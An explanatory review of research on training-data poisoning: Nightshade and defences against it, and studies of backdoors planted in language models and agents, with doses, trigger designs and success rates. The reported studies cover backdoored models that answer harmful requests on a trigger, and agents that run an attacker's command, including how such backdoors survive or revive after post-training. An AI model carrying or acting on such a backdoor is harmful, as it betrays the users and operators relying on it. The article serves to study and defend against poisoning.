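Instruction tuning, a part of post-training, removed most of the effect, and the larger models kept less of it. This is fairly reassuring for this kind of poison, but the largest model tested is small by commercial standards. The result for an opinion about aircraft also may not apply to a backdoor, which ordinary instruction examples may never activate. Before tuning, poison that made up only 0.001% of the text had a stronger effect on the larger models. The increase was 3.0 points for the smallest model and 11.2 for the largest, possibly because the larger models trained on more text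 and so saw more poison in total.

### Can a company clean Nightshade out of its pictures?

Shan and colleagues tested several defences in the original Nightshade paper. One was to discard images with unusually high training loss, a measure of how badly a model's output fits an example. This missed more than half of the poisoned images, enough for the attack to work. They also tried replacing every caption with one from a captioning model. That corrects a picture of a cat labelled "dog", but the model still captions an altered picture of a dog as "dog", which is the caption the poisoner wants.

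Recaptioning has since become standard. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) examined 13 well-known generators and found that every one released since DALL-E 3 in 2023 with documented captioning used a model to write captions. This rules out the crudest kind of poison for most new generators. Wu and Shan worked on both this paper and the Nightshade paper, but the two differ on whether clean-label poison made for one model works on others. The Nightshade experiments found 72–90% success across models, while the later paper describes such poison as probably having little effect. The Nightshade experiments covered generators from 2022 and 2023, so the later paper may be right about newer designs.

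Wu and colleagues then attacked the captioning model itself. For instance, they altered a picture of a statue so that the model described a cat. The generator then trained on a statue with a cat caption, so the company had produced ordinary dirty-label poison for itself. Three open captioning models gave the intended wrong caption for 71–93% of altered images. With 125 successfully mislabelled images per concept, the attack corrupted prompts in three generators 94–99% of the time. But it used a heavy dose of poison, a quarter of the 12,500 training pairs, because it targeted 25 concepts at once.

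Several simple defences worked until the attacker planned for them. Compressing each image as a JPEG before captioning reduced the share of wrong captions to zero, but an attack that allowed for compression brought it back to 89%. A filter that compared each picture with its caption caught all the poison while discarding 5% of clean pairs, but it caught only 6% of the poison from a revised attack. The attacker in these revised attacks knew exactly which defence the company used, which an outsider often won't know.

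A stronger method adds noise to each picture and has a diffusion model restore it. This left only 1.7% of the revised attack's images with the wrong caption. But it damaged clean pictures so much that a normal quality filter would discard more than a quarter of the training data, and cleaning 50,000 images took over 26 days on one graphics card. Wu and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to keep countering each other, making training on scraped pictures more expensive, which was the original goal of Nightshade's developers.

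The altered images also fooled commercial captioning services, with success rates of 42% for Microsoft's and 45% for Google's. After the researchers disclosed this, Microsoft replied that the issue had no security impact.

### Detecting and removing the changes

Nightshade is free to download, so anyone can make as many poisoned images as they like. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) used such images to train a detector. In the test, the detector identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. It could also remove Nightshade's changes, so a company could keep the picture instead of discarding it.

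*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* explains that LightShed uses a neural network that learns to ignore what a picture shows and reproduce only the alteration. If the reproduced pattern contains enough information, measured as entropy, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the pattern from it. This works because the alterations are much more regular than the pictures themselves. They follow the main lines and textures of the artwork instead of spreading out like random noise. Using both Glaze and Nightshade on a picture for extra protection makes the alteration easier to detect.

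These detection figures are much better than those for the filters in the original paper, and they seriously weaken the case that Nightshade can corrupt a model whose owner wants to stop it. A perfect score on a test set does not guarantee one on the web. If LightShed wrongly flagged one clean image in 10,000, a company would lose 60,000 images from a dataset of 600 million, which it could easily do without. In a University of Cambridge announcement, Foerster said that artists "are still at risk" and called for better protection.

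*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that LightShed failed to remove the changes made by Mist, a different protection tool. It also found that GPT-4o did the cleaning better than LightShed. Participants judged GPT-4o's results a closer fit to the intended concept in 87–100% of comparisons. If a general-purpose image model can do this, a company may not need a specialised tool for each kind of protection.

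*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig et al., 2024) tested attacks on Glaze and similar tools, but not on Nightshade. One of these earlier attacks adds noise to a picture and then uses an upscaling model to remove the noise. It may well weaken Nightshade too, but the experiments don't show that, though people sometimes cite the attack as proof that Nightshade doesn't work.

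Shan's group could release a new version of Nightshade that existing detectors miss. But a company can keep its scraped pictures and wait for a better detector, and artists cannot update those copies. The company therefore has the advantage over time, as long as it thinks the cleaning is worth paying for.

### Has anyone poisoned a real model?

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning. They found one domain in Conceptual Captions that had changed hands and now returned different pictures, but its owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advert. They found no malicious domains in LAION-400M, but they checked only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains where pictures had changed.

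Some people now poison training data openly as a protest. Poison Fountain, a 2026 campaign, asks website owners to feed corrupted material to AI companies' crawlers. Its supporters don't need to find expired domains or predict when a snapshot will be taken, because they control their websites. But the companies still choose which data to keep, and a public campaign gives them plenty of examples for building a filter.

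False answers from an AI search tool are weak evidence that such a campaign has worked. These tools fetch and summarise web pages when a user asks a question, so a false page can affect an answer the same day without changing the model, and the error may disappear once the page does. Poisoned training data would still affect answers after the page was gone, and when the model had no access to the web. Even then, researchers would have to rule out an ordinary mistake, ideally by comparing the model with one trained on the same data without the poison.

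No public evidence shows that Nightshade has damaged a deployed image generator. Shan and colleagues tested it only on models they had trained or updated themselves. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether images altered with Nightshade never reached a model, were filtered out, or were too few to matter.

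## Do larger language models need more poisoned documents?

Larger language models probably don't need more poisoned documents, at least for a simple backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted the same backdoor in language models of four sizes. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

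### 250 documents at every size

A language model reads text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. A common rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a larger model needs a larger dataset.

Souly and colleagues followed this rule to train models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, to vary the data without changing the model. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed randomly in the data, and repeated each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

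The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poison document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers had the model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the continuations' perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poison documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

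Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had needed the same share of the training data at both sizes, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

The "near-constant" number of poisoned documents needed may still grow somewhat with model size. The threshold lies between 100 and 250, so it could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest without showing up in the results. A large change seems unlikely, though, because the backdoor also appeared after models of different sizes had read similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the effect of their extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data help to separate these two effects, but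 they cover only a fourfold range.

A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Souly and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poison samples the model had seen. Packing many samples into one batch, the group of examples used for a single update, made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poison samples before it learns the behaviour.

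### A hundred times more clean data in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a part of post-training in which a model learns from example questions and answers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poison samples needed. The result was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poison samples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

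They fitted formulas to these results in which the number of poisoned samples needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so a hundredfold increase in data adds only three to five samples. They acknowledge that other formulas could fit the same range, so these formulas describe the experiments and may not hold far beyond them.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, mattered more than the amount of data. Cutting it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the number of poisoned samples needed for an attack success rate above 80% from 20 to 90. An attacker who doesn't know a company's training settings therefore can't rely on an exact count, even if the size of the dataset hardly matters.

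These behaviours are all fairly simple, and more complex ones may need more poison. The backdoors also slowly weakened when Pythia trained on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps. How quickly they weakened depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 later clean examples reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

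### Why "dog" is harder to poison than a rare phrase

Nightshade needed poison samples equal to about 2% of a concept's clean images, so the number required rose with the amount of clean data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number required barely changed as the clean data grew.

Both results make sense if poison competes only with clean examples that contradict it. A rare trigger phrase has almost none, because hardly any ordinary document contains the phrase, let alone follows it with sensible text. The word "dog" has hundreds of thousands in a large image dataset. This explanation is an interpretation, since neither group ran an experiment to test it, but it can be written as a simple formula:

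*p* ≈ *p*₀ + *k* · *c*

Here *p* is the number of poison samples needed to teach the association, and *c* is the number of clean examples that contradict it. *p*₀ is the number of poison samples needed when there are no contradicting examples, and *k* is the number of extra poison samples needed for each one, about 0.02 for Nightshade. As a dataset grows, *c* grows for "dog" but stays near zero for a rare trigger, so the number of poison samples needed for the trigger stays close to *p*₀.

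The design of the Llama experiment fits this account. The examples that contradicted the poison most directly were harmful requests followed by refusals, and Souly and colleagues always used as many of these as poison samples. The rest of the data, which grew a hundredfold, was harmless questions and answers. For Nightshade, the equivalent would be adding pictures of everything except dogs. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a company added many more refusals.

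The 2021 experiment by Carlini and Terzis, however, suggests that unrelated clean data may dilute the poison a little. Their trigger, a checkerboard patch, was as rare as a trigger could be, yet with 75 poison samples the backdoor weakened once the dataset passed a million pairs.

### What the theory predicts

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text as the poisoning rate rises. This is general damage, not a backdoor, but their mathematics includes the competition between clean and poisoned examples. In their training runs, the damage Δ roughly followed a power law:

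Δ ≈ *C* · ε^*a*

Here ε is the poisoning rate, *C* is a constant, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison becomes rarer. They proved that if the training objective changes smoothly with ε around a well-behaved optimum, *a* should generally be 2. Halving the poisoning rate would then cut the damage to a quarter. But the exponents in their runs were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

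To explain this, they built a simplified model that they could solve exactly. The model learns many separate features, and each training example carries information about only one. A few examples have very large values, so the model caps their influence. A higher cap preserves more of the information in clean data but lets poison do more harm. The exponent depends on *q*, which is larger when extreme values are rarer, and on how much clean data each feature has.

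| Case | Exponent *a* | Value when *q* = 2 | Damage left after halving the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few clean examples per feature | *q*/(*q* + 2) | 0.5 | 71% |
| Many clean examples per feature | 2 − 2/*q* | 1 | 50% |
| Smooth case, for comparison | 2 | 2 | 25% |

When clean examples are scarce, one poison sample can dominate the feature it affects. A lower poisoning rate then damages fewer features, but those it damages are still badly wrong. When clean examples are plentiful, every feature is exposed to some poison, but a lot of clean data dilutes it.

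The same model gives a formula for the error on a single feature, if we ignore the effect of the cap on clean examples:

error ≈ *s* · *p* / (*p* + *m* · *c*)

Here *s* is the shift that the poison pushes towards, and *m* is the average weight of a clean example. With no clean examples, a single poison sample moves the feature by the full *s*, but with many, *p* has to grow in proportion to *c* to keep the error the same. A rare trigger resembles the first case and "dog" the second, although Halder and colleagues do not apply their model to either.

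This supports the competition account as a mechanism but can't confirm the numbers, because a real language model's features overlap and one example affects many of them. Halder and colleagues also say that their link to language-model training rests on assumptions they haven't yet established, and that the power law may not hold at arbitrarily small poisoning rates. That limit could matter here, since the poisoning rate in the largest backdoored model was only 0.00016%.

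### False claims about ordinary subjects

Medical misinformation is a useful comparison because it targets ordinary concepts in a language model, without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues added false medical articles to the Pile, a public training dataset. The false articles competed with the Pile's large collection of medical papers and abstracts.

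Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the main result, that replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, or about 2,000 articles, increased harmful content by 4.8%. The damage was also hard to notice because, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that discusses the experiment, the poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks.

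Alber and colleagues used eight times as many documents as Souly and colleagues but only modestly changed what the model wrote, whereas Souly and colleagues' 250 documents reliably produced gibberish. This difference would be expected if correct vaccine information competes with the false articles. But the results can't be strictly compared, because one study measured a shift in how often a model makes false claims and the other measured a behaviour that appears in response to a trigger.

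In a passage quoted by TechSpot, Alber and colleagues also estimated that an attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times their figure of 2,000 for 20 times the data, so the estimate assumes that poisoned articles must make up a fixed share of the training data. The competition account also predicts an increase of this kind if correct medical text grows along with the dataset. If the required count is constant, 2,000 articles might still be enough. Nobody has trained the larger model to test this. Either number would be affordable, since Alber and colleagues generated 50,000 articles for less than $100.

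### Backdoors in agents

An agent is a language model that can act on a computer, for example by running commands. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoning only the pretraining data could make an agent run an attacker's command. This is harder than making a model produce gibberish, because the backdoor has to survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an agent.

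The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then post-trained the models on clean data in three stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. They tried two types of trigger, ordinary text that could appear naturally in a user's request and a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

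Under the main measure, a test prompt counts as a success if the agent runs the command at least once in 32 tries. This is reasonable because an attacker may well get many chances, but it gives much higher success rates than a single try would. The table shows averages over three runs, measured after all post-training.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, any of 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
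|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Models trained without poison never ran the command. Poisoned models ran it in at most 0.06% of tries on similar tasks without the trigger, and performed about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

The ordinary trigger worked better than the rare one, even though a rare trigger should have less competition. The test prompts probably explain part of the gap. Prompts with the ordinary trigger asked for set-up work, where the attacker's command would look fairly natural, while the rare trigger appeared in unrelated tasks. The style of the poisoned documents also mattered a great deal. With a different style, the same rate of poison reached only 3.2% in the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, even with 32 tries.

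All three sizes had the same amounts of clean and poisoned data, so the larger models were more vulnerable to the same dose. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted opinions, as the larger models generally kept less of the effect after instruction tuning. The two studies examined different behaviours and used different training, and neither tested a model with more than 4 billion parameters, so it's unclear which pattern would hold in a commercial model.

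A rate of 0.1% is also a large number of poisoned documents, about 500,000. Hu and colleagues ran smaller tests with far fewer poisoned documents. The next table gives the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries, after all post-training. A dash means they did not run that combination.

| Parameters | Trigger | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
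| 0.6 billion | rare | 15 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | rare | 40 billion | 0% | – | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | rare | 100 billion | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 billion | ordinary | 15 billion | 0% | 0% | – |
| 1.7 billion | ordinary | 40 billion | 0% | 0% | – |
| 4 billion | ordinary | 100 billion | 0% | – | – |

In a single try, the 20.8% figure falls to 2.24%, and every other figure is 0.07% or less. The paper's abstract correctly says that the attack still works at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, referring to the 1.4% result from 2,500 documents. However, that agent would run the command only about once in 1,400 attempts.

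These results neither confirm nor rule out that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. With 50,000 poisoned documents, success rose from 0.6% to 20.8% and then fell to 0.8% as the models and datasets grew, which fits no simple rule. Each figure comes from one run, and results vary widely between runs. At the full dose, which is ten times larger, three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 0.3% to 9.4% with the rare trigger, all below the 20.8% from the single run with 50,000 documents.

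The table shows that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. That number failed in all five runs that used it, including one on only 15 billion tokens, about the amount of data on which 250 documents had been enough to produce gibberish. The agent's behaviour is more complex than gibberish and also had to survive post-training, and the experiments do not separate the effects of these two differences.

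### Does clean post-training remove a backdoor?

Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through post-training, but they ran a small test on models with the language-switching backdoor. They fine-tuned these on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. A hundred examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. The test favoured the defender, because the clean examples targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, which a company usually won't know.

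Training on preferred answers can have the same effect. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, or 90 of 4,500, made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then reduced the success rate to nearly zero in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

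Hu and colleagues trained their agents on preference data from the same public collection, but this barely weakened the backdoor. The ordinary trigger's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 92.0% to 91.3%. This is probably because the collection teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which opposes the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted but has little to do with running a command. If so, clean post-training, like clean pretraining data, weakens a backdoor mainly when it contradicts the planted behaviour. The two backdoors were also planted at different stages and in very different doses, so the comparison is only suggestive.

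In the agents, the backdoor worked more often after the first stage of post-training. The ordinary trigger's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after fine-tuning, because the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. A company that tested only the pretrained model could therefore badly underestimate the backdoor's success rate.

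A backdoor that seems to be gone may also come back. Sanderson and colleagues describe theirs as deactivated because a little poison in the preference data revived it. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time after they poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples and then 1% of the preference pairs. When they poisoned only the preference pairs, they needed 2% to reach 100%. With a different method of preference training, poisoning 5% of the pairs had little effect alone but revived a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Poisoning this data would be harder for an outsider than posting web pages, since companies usually choose their post-training data more carefully, but some of it comes from outside contractors.
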